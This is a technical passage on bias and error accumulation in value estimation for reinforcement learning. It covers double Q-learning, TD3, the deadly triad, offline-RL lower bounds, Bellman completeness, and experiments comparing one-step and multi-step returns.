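### Double Q-learning

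Maximization bias arises because the same noisy estimates choose an action and supply its value. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning divides these tasks between two critics, A and B:

1. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the program chooses at random which critic to update. Suppose it chooses A.
2. It finds the action a* that has the largest estimate in s′ according to A.
3. It looks up B's estimate for that action and forms the target r + γQ_B(s′, a*).
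4. It moves Q_A(s, a) toward this target.

An update to B swaps the roles. In the example with four equally good actions, A's estimate for the action it picks is still too high by 0.6 on average. But B learned from different moves, so its error for that action is zero on average, and the bias disappears. In roulette, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning did.

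However, double Q-learning can underestimate when the actions differ in value. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the noise is again between −1 and +1. Critic A picks the worse action one time in eight, and B correctly values it at zero on average. The average estimate is then 0.875, which is 0.125 too low, whereas ordinary Q-learning would be only about 0.04 too high. Van Hasselt proves that if both critics are unbiased, the estimate is never too high on average, and is too low whenever A might pick a suboptimal action.

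Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted the idea to neural networks as Double DQN. The current network chooses the action and the target network estimates its value, so the program needs no additional network. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. Lower bias did not help in every game, and in Centipede the score fell from 63% to 21%.

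The current and target networks still tend to overrate the same actions. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two sets of estimates, each on targets from the other and on separate batches of data. This reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and scored higher in 47 of 57 Atari games, although training took 11% longer. The two sets still shared most of the network's layers.

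### Taking the lower of two critics

Robots with continuous controls have too many possible actions for a program to compare them all. *Actor-critic* methods therefore train a second network, the actor, by gradually adjusting it to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) showed in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that this also causes overestimation. The Double DQN remedy barely helped, because the actor changes slowly and the current and target networks are nearly identical. Using two actor-critic pairs worked better, but the critics shared data and used each other's estimates as targets, so their errors were not independent.

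Their method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\ Q_2(s',a')\big)$$

The actor, which trains against the first critic, chooses a′, and target networks for the two critics estimate its value. Both critics then train toward the same target, y, which uses the lower of the two estimates. Compared with using the first critic alone, adding the second therefore can't increase the overestimation, and it removes some whenever the second estimate is lower.

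The table compares the average bias from taking one maximum under the three methods. Each critic has independent noise between −1 and +1, and the first critic chooses the action.

| True values of the actions | One critic | Double Q-learning | Lower of two critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions, all equal | +0.60 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Two actions, equal | +0.33 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Two actions, 1 apart | +0.04 | −0.13 | −0.38 |
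| Two actions, 2 apart | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

Taking the lower of two estimates overcorrects most when one action is clearly better. In the last row, there is no maximization bias to remove, but the lower of two noisy estimates is still too low on average. A bias of −0.33 repeated at every step grows to −33 with γ = 0.99. The effect is smaller for real critics because they share data and targets, so their estimates differ less than those of independent critics would.

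Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread their low values. But when the minimum lowers the value of the action the actor does choose, the target passes that error back to earlier estimates. An avoided action also yields no new data to correct its estimate. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that underestimation can create several suboptimal stable solutions, so training may settle on a poor policy. In a critic that predicts harm, a low estimate is the optimistic one, so taking the minimum would understate the danger.

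Other methods let the engineer adjust the correction. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes one that mixes the minimum of two critics' estimates with their average. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the minimum over a chosen number of estimates and reports experiments in which underestimation was not preferable to overestimation. The right setting varies because the size of the bias depends on the problem, as *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) notes for both ordinary and double Q-learning.

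None of these fixes is enough when actions are absent from the data. TD3, a standard method, failed on near-optimal logs in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, even though it uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Both critics can overrate the same absent action, and there is no new experience to correct them.

Kumar and colleagues instead restrict which actions the target may use. Their method, BEAR, trains the actor to choose only actions that the logged policy had a reasonable chance of taking, but lets it choose them more or less often than that policy did. Allowing fewer actions prevents more of the errors that come from actions missing from the logs, but may rule out the best policy. On datasets of a million moves, BEAR was the only method they tested that learned from both random and near-optimal logs. Another method, which stayed closer to the logged behavior, did well on the near-optimal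 logs but failed on the random ones, where it mostly imitated random actions. BEAR's performance still sometimes declined during long training runs.

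## When do errors grow exponentially instead of steadily?

The bounds for approximate value iteration assume that each round adds a fitting error of at most η. If the fitting error grows with the estimates, the total error can grow exponentially instead of adding up steadily. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) gave an example of this with only two states in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*.

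### Two states and one weight

State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The critic has a single weight w and estimates state 1 at w and state 2 at 2w, so it matches the true values exactly when w is zero.

Suppose that γ = 0.99 and w starts at 1, so the estimates are 1 and 2. Both states lead to state 2, so both targets are 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. A table would store 1.98 for each state, and further backups would shrink both entries toward zero. This critic can't do that, because its second estimate is always twice its first. The least-squares fit picks the new weight w′ that minimizes

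$$(w' - 2\gamma w)^2 + (2w' - 2\gamma w)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w' = \tfrac{6}{5}\,\gamma\, w$$

The new estimates are 1.188 and 2.376. The backup reduced the largest error from 2 to 1.98, but the fit then raised it to 2.376. Each further round multiplies w by 1.188, so after 100 rounds w is about 30 million. w grows exponentially for any γ above 5/6, unless it starts at exactly zero.

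The identity for fixed policies still holds, but the residuals here are −0.98w in state 1 and 0.02w in state 2, so they grow as fast as the estimates do.

### The deadly triad

This failure comes from combining bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data, which researchers call the *deadly triad*. With function approximation, different states share weights, so changing one estimate changes others. The data is off-policy even though the example has no actions to choose between. The fit gives the two states equal weight, but an agent in this task passes through state 1 at most once and spends the rest of its time in state 2.

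Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the divergence. Monte Carlo learning doesn't bootstrap, and since every observed return is zero, its first fit sets w to zero. A table doesn't share weights, so each backup shrinks the largest error by 1%. To see the effect of on-policy data, let p be the share of the fit's weight that goes to state 2. Each round then multiplies w by

$$\frac{2\gamma(1+p)}{1+3p}$$

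With γ = 0.99, this factor falls below 1 once p exceeds about 0.96. If an agent starts in state 1 and we discount later visits by γ per step, state 2 receives 99% of the weight, and w shrinks by about 0.75% per round. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved more generally that TD learning with a linear critic converges if it samples states as often as the policy visits them.

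Monte Carlo learning and on-policy data make it hard to reuse old logs, and tables are too large for most tasks. A milder remedy is to restrict the function approximator. In their 1996 paper, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy divide the states into groups and store one value per group. That value is an average of several targets, which can't exceed the largest of them, so the fit no longer undoes the shrinkage from the backup. If the optimal values within each group differ by at most e, the estimates end up within e/(1−γ) of the optimal values. But the method needs groups of states with similar values, and the program is still learning those values.

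The triad makes divergence possible, not certain. DQN combines all three ingredients and still played Pong optimally.

### A task that no algorithm can solve cheaply

One algorithm fails on the two-state example, but others handle it easily. Residual minimization, for instance, would set w to zero at once. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) asked whether any algorithm could avoid exponential growth in general.

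In their setting, a task lasts H steps, and d numbers called *features* describe each state and action. The critic is a weighted sum of the features, with separate weights for each step. Wang and colleagues make two generous assumptions:

- For every policy, some choice of weights gives the exact values. Researchers call this *realizability*.
- The data cover all d directions of the feature space equally well, which is the best coverage possible.

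With one step, this is ordinary regression, and the squared error is proportional to d/n for n samples. Wang and colleagues prove that with H steps, every algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability.

With d = 8, their construction has four ordinary states and one special state at each step. In an ordinary state, the first action leads to the special state of the next step, and the second leads to the next step's ordinary state with the same number. From a special state, both actions lead to the next special state. The log contains every action in every ordinary state but none in the special states.

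The features of a special state are the sum of the four ordinary states' features for the first action, divided by 2 to keep their length at 1. A linear critic must therefore value the special state at half the sum of those four values. In this task the four values are always equal, so the special state is worth twice as much as each of them. One step earlier, an ordinary state whose first action leads to that special state has the same value as it, because the move earns no reward. The special state at that earlier step is therefore worth twice as much as the one that follows it.

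On the last step, each ordinary state pays +1 or −1 on a coin toss, with an average of r₀. The special state of the first step is therefore worth 2^H × r₀. Suppose an algorithm has to tell apart two versions of the task. In one, the coin is fair and every value is zero. In the other, r₀ is 2^(−H) and the first special state is worth 1. This difference in value comes mostly from rewards in special states, which the log doesn't contain, so the log differs between the two versions only in the coin's slight bias. With 10 steps, the bias is 1/1,024, and detecting it takes on the order of a million tosses. With 20 steps, it takes on the order of a trillion.

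For general d, each step multiplies the value by √(d/2), and a least-squares critic multiplies its errors in the same way. All four ordinary states of a step use the same special state's estimate as their target, so they have the same error and it can't cancel out. The fit then doubles this error when it extrapolates to the special state of their own step.

The theorem also applies to finding a good policy. If an agent had to choose at the start between a fixed reward of 0.5 and this task, it would need to know whether the task is worth 0 or 1 to choose well. A polynomial number of samples is enough if the agent can collect new runs with the policies it is considering, so the difficulty comes from having only the log.

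Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett extended the result to discounted tasks without a fixed end in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021). The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with dγ² whenever dγ² is above 1. If the feature coverage is slightly worse than the best possible, by about 2% at γ = 0.99, even unlimited data may not be enough. In that case, every recorded move earns no reward and goes from a state the critic values at γw to one it values at w, where w is the critic's weight. The target is then γw, which equals the critic's estimate for any w, so every critic has a residual of zero on all the data.

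Both results depend on policies that leave the logged distribution quickly. Wang and colleagues prove that the squared error of least-squares evaluation grows at most in proportion to the product C₁ × C₂ × … × C_H. Each coefficient measures how much more weight the next states put on some direction of the feature space than the data do. In the construction above, most of the coefficients are about d/2, but even if each were only 1.1, the product over 100 steps would be about 14,000. The product stays bounded over long tasks only if the coefficients exceed 1 by no more than about 1/H on average. In practice, this requires the evaluated policy to be very similar to the one that collected the data.

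### Data that cover the states

The log in this construction covers the features but not the special states. A stronger requirement is that the data include every state and action that any policy might reach. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the concentrability coefficient is then

$$C_0 = \max_{\pi,\,h,\,s,\,a}\ \frac{\nu^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

Here ν is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and μ is the share of that step's data that has the same state and action. If C₀ is 20, every state-action pair appears in the data at least one-twentieth as often as it would under any policy. In Wang and colleagues' construction, C₀ is infinite.

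A small C₀ is often implausible. Suppose a program collects data from a 20-step combination lock by choosing actions at random. The best policy always reaches the last correct action, but the program does so only about once in a million runs, so C₀ is at least a million. In some environments, C₀ is this large for any log. If a deterministic task branches in two at each of 20 steps and the branches never rejoin, there are about a million final states. For each state, some policy always reaches it, but at least one state must make up a millionth or less of any log's final states.

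*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a weaker condition, *single-policy concentrability*, which requires the data to cover only one policy chosen for comparison. A log from skilled human operators could plausibly meet this condition for policies similar to theirs. For methods that deliberately give low values to poorly covered actions, the condition guarantees only that the learned policy does about as well as the comparison policy.

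Full concentrability alone doesn't restore polynomial growth. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) cites a 2022 proof by Foster and others that the number of samples may have to grow with the number of states, even if the critic can represent the values of every policy.

### Critics that can represent their own targets

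The usual extra condition is *Bellman completeness*. Let 𝓕 be the set of all functions that the critic can represent, and let T^π be the backup for policy π. The set is complete if

$$T^\pi f \in \mathcal{F} \quad\text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}$$

This condition means that the critic can represent the targets its estimates produce, whatever those estimates are. The two-state critic does not meet this condition, because a backup turns its estimates, w and 2w, into two equal numbers.

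Wang and colleagues' construction also fails this condition. Suppose the estimate for the next special state is v. The backup assigns v to each ordinary state that leads there, and v plus a fixed reward to the special state of the same step. With d = 8, a linear critic must value that special state at 2v, so it can represent the targets only if v equals the fixed reward, which is true only when v is correct. Realizability guarantees that the critic can represent the correct values, but training has to pass through incorrect estimates, whose targets the critic can't represent.

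With a complete critic, each fit can match its targets up to sampling error, so it no longer multiplies earlier errors. Tkachuk and colleagues explain that if completeness and concentrability both hold, fitted Q-evaluation needs only a polynomial number of samples, regardless of how many states there are.

Completeness holds for tables and in *linear MDPs*, tasks whose expected rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in the features. For other critics it is hard to establish, and a larger critic isn't necessarily closer to it. In the two-state example, a critic that always outputs zero is complete. Adding the weight w breaks completeness, and giving each state its own weight restores it. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding even one function to a complete set can break completeness, and *A Tutorial* (2025) raises the same objection. A very large neural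 network may be able to fit almost any target on its training data, which would bring it close to completeness there. But checking this for every setting of its weights would require exact backups, and therefore a full model of the environment.

Completeness also can't always make up for weaker coverage. Earlier work had shown that learning is possible from data that cover only part of the task if a linear critic can represent the optimal values and is complete for the best-policy backup. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that these two conditions aren't enough for critics in general.

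### Doing without completeness

Requiring even better coverage is one way to avoid assuming completeness. In *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, Xie and Jiang (2021) compare candidate critics two at a time. For each comparison, their method groups state-action pairs so that each critic gives the same rounded value to every member of a group. It then applies a backup that averages the targets within each group, and measures the distance between each critic and its own backup. Averaging within groups is stable for the same reason as in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's method. The method selects the critic whose largest distance across all comparisons is smallest.

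If C measures coverage and the best candidate is off by at most ε, the chosen critic's greedy policy loses at most

$$\frac{(4 + 8\sqrt{C})\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

plus a term that shrinks with more data. This grows with the square of the horizon, not exponentially. However, the coverage condition limits how much more likely any single move can make a state than the state's share of the data. In a deterministic task with a million reachable states, C is at least a million. The number of samples in the guarantee also grows with 1/(1−γ)⁸, which is 10¹⁶ at γ = 0.99, and comparing every pair is impractical for anything but a short list of critics.

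Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, instead change the weights in the regression. They attribute the instability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring error. A least-squares fit doesn't increase the distance between two sets of estimates when that distance is averaged over the training data. A backup shrinks the distance when it is averaged over the states and actions that the evaluated policy visits. When the two averages differ, the fit can undo this shrinkage, as it did in the two-state example.

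Their method therefore weights each recorded move's squared error by how often the policy would visit that state and action, divided by how often the pair appears in the data. Visits k steps ahead count in proportion to β^k, where β is between γ² and 1. Each round then multiplies the distance by at most γ/√β. If the critic can't represent the true values, the final error is at most 1/(1−γ/√β) times the smallest error the critic could achieve, apart from sampling error and errors in the weights. With β = γ = 0.98, that multiplier is about 100.

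With exact weights, the method stayed stable in a version of Leemon Baird's classic seven-state example and in randomly generated tasks, where the unweighted method converged slowly or diverged. Van der Laan and Kallus then estimated the weights from data in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. Over 50 datasets of 25,000 moves each, weighting reduced the average error in the policy's value from 6.0 to 5.1 and did better on 44 of the datasets. The gain is modest, and the proof doesn't cover standard neural networks of fixed size. Weighting also can't help with states that are missing from the data, so it would not help in Wang and colleagues' construction.

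Tkachuk and colleagues keep concentrability and the assumption that every policy's values are linear, but they replace completeness with data from whole runs. They first observe that completeness can fail in states where the choice of action hardly matters. In their example, one action gives an immediate reward of 1, while the other gives 0.5 and leads to a state worth 0.5. Both actions are worth 1, so they can have identical features. If the critic wrongly values the later state at 0.3, the targets become 1 and 0.8, and the critic cannot represent the difference.

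Their method skips such states. It adds up the recorded rewards until the run reaches a state where the choice matters, and only then uses an estimate. This requires complete runs, because a log of separate moves doesn't show what happened after each one. The states to skip aren't known in advance, so the method considers many possible sets of them. Tkachuk and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm for a related method that searches for a good policy.

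If the logging policy is known, evaluating a policy to within ε takes a number of runs on the order of

$$\frac{C_0^5\, H^7\, d^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. With C₀ = 2, d = 8 and ε = 0.5, this expression is about 660 billion for 10 steps, far more than the million or so samples in the exponential lower bound. For 100 steps it is about 7 × 10¹⁸, while (d/2)^H is about 10⁶⁰. Polynomial growth therefore matters for long tasks, but it doesn't make the number of runs affordable. The assumption about every policy is also essential. Tkachuk and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that, if the critic can represent only the values of the policy under evaluation, the number of runs may have to grow exponentially with the horizon.

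The table gives the growth rates for value errors or, in the squared case, for the loss of a greedy policy. The last column shows the effect of increasing the horizon from 100 to 400 steps. The exponential case assumes that each step multiplies the error by 1.1.

| Growth with the horizon | Condition | From 100 to 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | Fixed policy; residuals average zero and are uncorrelated between steps | 2 times |
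| Linear | Fixed policy; residuals stay below a fixed limit everywhere, but may all share a sign | 4 times |
| Squared | Greedy policy; fitting errors stay below a fixed limit, or Xie and Jiang's coverage condition holds | 16 times |
| Exponential | Off-policy data and a critic that can't represent its own targets, so that fits can multiply earlier errors | About 2.6 trillion times |

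## Does the accumulation show up in controlled experiments?

The growth rates in the table depend on how the residuals behave in a trained network. Researchers can't determine that from theory, so they have to train a network and measure its errors.

### A lock with a known answer

Park and colleagues tested this on the combination lock, with 256 to 4,096 states and no discounting. They shuffled the order of the states and drew the correct action for each at random, so the network had to memorize every answer. They trained two versions of DQN, both with double Q-learning. One used the usual one-step target, and the other added up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. With the 64-step target, value in the longest lock passes through about 64 estimates on its way to the start, instead of about 4,096.

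Each critic trained on the data that suited it best. The one-step critic trained on single moves, spread evenly over all states and actions. The 64-step critic trained on 64-move segments that were either all correct or all wrong, so a return that began with a correct move never included a later mistake. A return that began with a wrong move included 63 more wrong moves, which makes wrong moves look worse than they are but doesn't change which action looks best.

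The two critics had similar training errors, but the one-step critic had much larger value errors, and its success rate fell faster as the lock grew longer. Its value error also increased with distance from the goal, as expected if the residuals from later steps add up. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues repeated the test with a modified lock and different data. The one-step critic's error grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states, while the 64-step critic's did not. However, the 64-step critic's errors became very large when about 12% of the segments contained a wrong move.

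A thousandfold increase is far more than accumulation alone would produce. In a lock eight times as long, the error would grow 2.8 times under the square-root law, or 8 times if the residuals all shared a sign. The residuals were therefore probably larger in the longer locks, perhaps because training had not finished. If the target network moves half a percent toward the critic at each update, as it did in Park and colleagues' test, each backup lags by about 200 updates. Carrying value back through 4,096 states then takes about 820,000 updates, and Xu and colleagues trained for only a million. Park and colleagues trained for five million, so slow training is a less likely explanation for their result.

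### Estimates outside the possible range

Some value estimates can be recognized as impossible even when nobody knows the true values. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, counted such estimates in 57 Atari games. They limited every reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so every true value had to lie between −100 and 100. They trained 336 variants of DQN three times on each game, for a total of about 57,000 runs.

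Estimates often left the possible range, and many grew to over a million before shrinking back, but unlike the critic in the two-state example, no run diverged without limit. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern by giving that critic one more adjustable weight. Its estimates first appear to diverge, then settle at the correct value of zero.

In Q-learning without a target network, value estimates left the possible range in 61% of runs, including 94% of runs with one-step targets and 21% of runs with ten-step targets. With Double DQN, this happened in about 10% of runs overall. Replaying moves with large TD errors more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the share from 2% to 23% for Double DQN and from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning.

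With plain Q-learning, larger networks produced impossible estimates in 67% of runs, compared with 53% for the smallest networks. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable because they can behave more like a table. The larger networks still played better.

Runs with impossible estimates usually scored poorly. A few scored reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, because their errors left the ranking of the actions roughly intact. The counts exclude many serious errors, since an estimate of 90 for a state worth 5 is within the possible range. Longer returns would reduce both steady and exponential growth, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the impossible estimates.

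### When extra data make the estimate worse

Wang, Foster and Kakade proved their exponential lower bound with a task that they designed to be difficult. Two of them later tested ordinary tasks, with features that should suit the critic well. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained an agent on each of six standard control tasks, using DQN or TD3. They kept its final policy as the one to evaluate, and the last hidden layer of its critic as a fixed set of features.
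2. They recorded a million moves from that policy and added moves from other policies, without removing any of the original million.
3. They used the combined data to train a new linear critic on the fixed features, and compared its estimates with the policy's true values.

The features came from a network that had already learned the same task, so they should be able to represent the policy's values. The target contains no maximum because the policy is fixed, so maximization bias can't explain the errors.

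The estimates were accurate when the data came only from the evaluated policy, and extra data generally made them worse. One of the two methods, least-squares temporal difference learning, solves directly for the weights at which a linear critic best matches its own targets. On the simulated Walker2d robot, this method's typical error was 14 with the original data, and the true values averaged about 337. Adding half a million random moves raised the error to 33, and adding two million raised it to 68.

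Fitted Q-evaluation, the other method, sometimes failed completely. For each task, Wang and colleagues chose four weaker policies and added a million moves from one of them at a time to the data, giving 24 cases. The typical error exceeded 1,000 in nine of these, and in some cases it grew exponentially with the number of rounds. In 19 of the 24, the error was larger than the true difference in value between the evaluated policy and the weaker one, so the estimate couldn't reliably show which policy was better.

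The failures were also hard to predict. On Walker2d, the error exceeded 1,000 with data from the second-best of the four weaker policies but was only 43 with data from the third-best.

These conditions were unusually favorable. At least a third of the data always came from the evaluated policy. Wang and colleagues also chose the strength of the regularization, a penalty on large weights, by checking which setting gave the smallest true error, which can't be done with only a log. But their critic was linear and couldn't adjust its features, and fitted Q-evaluation did better with a full neural network in Fujimoto and colleagues' tests. The experiment therefore shows that good features don't prevent large errors, but it doesn't show how often deep critics make them.

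### A billion transitions

Park and colleagues then asked whether more data and larger networks could overcome a long horizon. They chose four simulated tasks that no offline method was known to solve. In one, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, the arm solves a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, similar to the game Lights Out. In the fourth, a humanoid robot walks through a large maze. Each task had five test goals, and the datasets ranged from one million to one billion transitions.

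They also removed other likely causes of failure. The networks received exact positions instead of camera images, and the test goals required only behavior like that in the data. Standard methods did well on easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, with data from the same scripts, which suggests the scripts produced suitable data.

The main standard method was SAC+BC, which combines soft actor-critic with a penalty for straying from the logged actions. On the 20-button puzzle, it succeeded in 17% of trials with a million transitions and 16% with a billion. With a billion, it reached the first of five test goals in 79% of trials and never reached the other four. It failed every trial with eight cubes.

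Park and colleagues enlarged the network to 591 million parameters, about 35 times the usual size, which improved some results but didn't solve the tasks. They also tried Transformers, ten critics instead of two, and other changes to the network and training. Larger batches, weight decay and training five times as long helped in the maze but not on the other three tasks, and residual minimization didn't work at all.

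In the cleanest test of the horizon, Park and colleagues increased the number of recorded rewards in SAC+BC's target from one to 25 on the puzzles and 50 on the other tasks. They kept the network the same but tuned the penalty for straying from the log separately. With a billion transitions, the longer target raised success from 16% to 71% on the 20-button puzzle and from 16% to 36% on the 24-button one, but made no difference on the task with eight cubes.

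Their own method, SHARSA, shortens the chain of decisions as well as the chain of estimates. It works in four steps:

1. A network trained to imitate the log proposes 32 subgoals, each a situation the robot might reach in 25 or 50 steps.
2. A critic estimates the value of each subgoal.
3. SHARSA picks the subgoal with the highest estimate.
4. A second imitation network chooses the individual movements that lead there.

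The critic treats each segment between subgoals as a single decision, so in a maze run of 4,000 steps, value passes through about 80 estimates instead of 4,000. The critic's targets also use the value of the logged behavior instead of a maximum over actions, which avoids maximization bias during training. A variant called double SHARSA adds a second critic to choose among candidate movements.

The table gives success rates in percent. "Two-level imitation" uses subgoals but no value function.

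| Task | Transitions | One-step SAC+BC | SAC+BC with longer returns | Two-level imitation | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 27 | 21 | 16 |
| 20-button puzzle | 1 billion | 16 | 71 | 5 | 96 | 98 |
| 24-button puzzle | 1 billion | 16 | 36 | 4 | 71 | 72 |
| Humanoid maze | 100 million | 36 | 91 | 27 | 53 | 68 |

SHARSA did far better than the standard methods on both puzzles, but it didn't master all four tasks. With eight cubes, its success rate fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew from 100 million transitions to a billion. In the maze, it did worse than simply using longer returns. SHARSA also assumes that the logged behavior is close to optimal within each short segment. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies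 indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic tasks with unlimited data.

### Other explanations

Park and colleagues measured value errors only in the combination lock. In the robotics tasks they measured success rates, so their evidence that errors accumulate there is indirect.

Some of the failures came from the policy rather than the critic. Even with perfect values, a network must still learn which movement to make in each situation, and this gets harder as the goal gets further away. With eight cubes, longer returns never succeeded, while two-level imitation reached 27% success without any value function. In the maze, HIQL, which learned its values from one-step targets but used a two-level policy, succeeded in 76% of trials with 100 million transitions. One-step values can therefore support a fairly good policy on a long task. The puzzles are better evidence for accumulation, because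 longer returns helped there and a two-level policy alone hardly did.

Removing bootstrapping altogether wasn't enough either. Contrastive reinforcement learning, a standard method that learns from complete outcomes, averaged 76% in the maze with 100 million transitions, although its results varied widely between runs. With a billion transitions, it succeeded in 19% and 12% of trials on the two puzzles and failed every trial with eight cubes. These failures don't rule out error accumulation, because the method estimates the value of the logged behavior, which didn't aim for the test goals.

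Another possible explanation is that the experiments didn't try the right settings. Park and colleagues acknowledge that one-step learning might succeed with a much larger network and a very low learning rate, but they argue that a method needing an impractical amount of computation still scales poorly. Their largest network already took eight days to train.

The length of the chain may also be only part of the cause. Xu and colleagues' method extends a target only when the recorded action looks at least as good as the alternatives. On a related set of robotics tasks, 77% of its targets still covered one step and none covered more than six, yet it succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 49% for the best method using fixed-length returns.

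All these experiments used simulations, and most of the robotics data came from scripts. A real robot's sensors and surroundings add random variation, which makes long returns noisier. Mistakes in human demonstrations would also lower those returns. The measured advantage of longer returns may therefore be smaller outside simulation.

Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, tested the same large humanoid maze with a different type of policy and further practice after offline training. One-step learning never reached any of the five goals. No reward in their version was positive, so no true value could be above zero, but in 14 of 15 runs the average estimate rose above zero and grew to more than 900. Errors that large and all in one direction suggest runaway overestimation rather than the slow accumulation of random errors.

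Their results for longer returns differ from those of Park and colleagues. Success peaked at 38% with four-step returns and fell to 6% with 64-step returns, while Park and colleagues reached 91% with 50-step returns. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. When Park and colleagues used only a million transitions, 50-step returns succeeded in 1% of maze trials, compared with 3% for one-step targets. With ten million, the success rates rose to 82% and 25%. The puzzles showed a similar pattern. With a million transitions, longer returns failed every trial, while one-step targets succeeded in 17% of trials on one puzzle and 9% on the other.

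## Does shortening the chain of backups fix the problem?

In the robotics experiments, longer returns sometimes helped a lot and sometimes made learning worse. They pass value through fewer estimates, but they include the results of more recorded actions, some of which may have been poor. Several newer methods try to shorten the chain without learning from the poor actions.

### n-step returns and λ-returns

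As a formula, the n-step return is

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

With n = 1, the n-step target is the ordinary TD target. If the n steps reach the end of the task, it is the Monte Carlo return. In a task of H steps, value passes back through about H/n estimates to reach the start.

The *λ-return* averages the n-step returns of every length. Each extra step multiplies the weight by λ, a number between 0 and 1:

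$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)}$$

The average length is 1/(1−λ), so λ = 0.9 corresponds to about 10 steps.

A longer return can make the target less accurate. Suppose a robot in the ten-cell corridor drives from cell 5 to cell 6, backs into cell 5 and drives to cell 6 again. Going forward from cell 5 is worth −5 under the forward policy. If every estimate is correct, the one-step target is −1 − 4 = −5. The three-step target is −3 − 4 = −7, because the target for the first action includes the two extra steps caused by backing up later.

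The general rule uses the *advantage* of an action, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which measures how much better the action is than what the policy would normally do. Backing up from cell 6 has an advantage of −2. Without discounting or chance, each recorded reward plus the true value of the next state equals the value of the current state plus the advantage of the recorded action. Applying this along the whole segment gives

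$$G_t^{(n)} - Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} A^\pi(s_{t+j},a_{t+j}) + \varepsilon(s_{t+n})$$

where the last term is the value error of the final estimate. The first action is missing from the sum because it is the one that the target evaluates. In a λ-return, the advantage of the action j steps ahead counts (γλ)^j times, so distant mistakes matter less but never drop out entirely.

If the log comes from the policy being evaluated, the advantages average zero and a longer return adds only random variation. If the evaluated policy is close to optimal, few logged actions have a positive advantage, so the biases share a sign and add up. This bias makes a reward critic too pessimistic, but a cost critic trained on data from unusually careful operators could underestimate the danger of a less careful policy.

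### The best length for a given log

Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in one formula for the error at the start of a task:

$$\text{error}^2 \approx \frac{H}{n}\,L + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^2 H^2 \bar{A}^2$$

L is the mean squared residual of the n-step targets, and Ā is the average advantage of the recorded actions that the targets follow. The first term is the square-root law for a chain with H/n links. The second term is the square of a bias that grows linearly, because the targets follow all but H/n of the recorded actions.

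If L is the same for every n, the formula is smallest when

$$\frac{1}{n} = 1 - \frac{L}{2H\bar{A}^2}$$

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the longest possible return is best. Suppose a task lasts 1,000 steps, the typical residual is 0.1, and each wrong move lowers the total reward by 2, as in the corridor. The table gives the typical error at the start for three logs.

| Steps in the return | One wrong move in 1,600 | One in 800 | One in 400 |
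|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 2.56 | 3.35 |
| 5 | 1.73 | 2.45 | 4.24 |
| 50 | 1.30 | 2.49 | 4.92 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 5.00 |

When one move in 800 is wrong, the best return length is n = 5 steps, although anything longer is almost as good. Halving the mistake rate makes the full return best, and doubling it makes the one-step target best. The bias reaches 80% of its limit by n = 5, so an intermediate n rarely helps much. A log often contains both careful and careless stretches, so no single n suits all of it.

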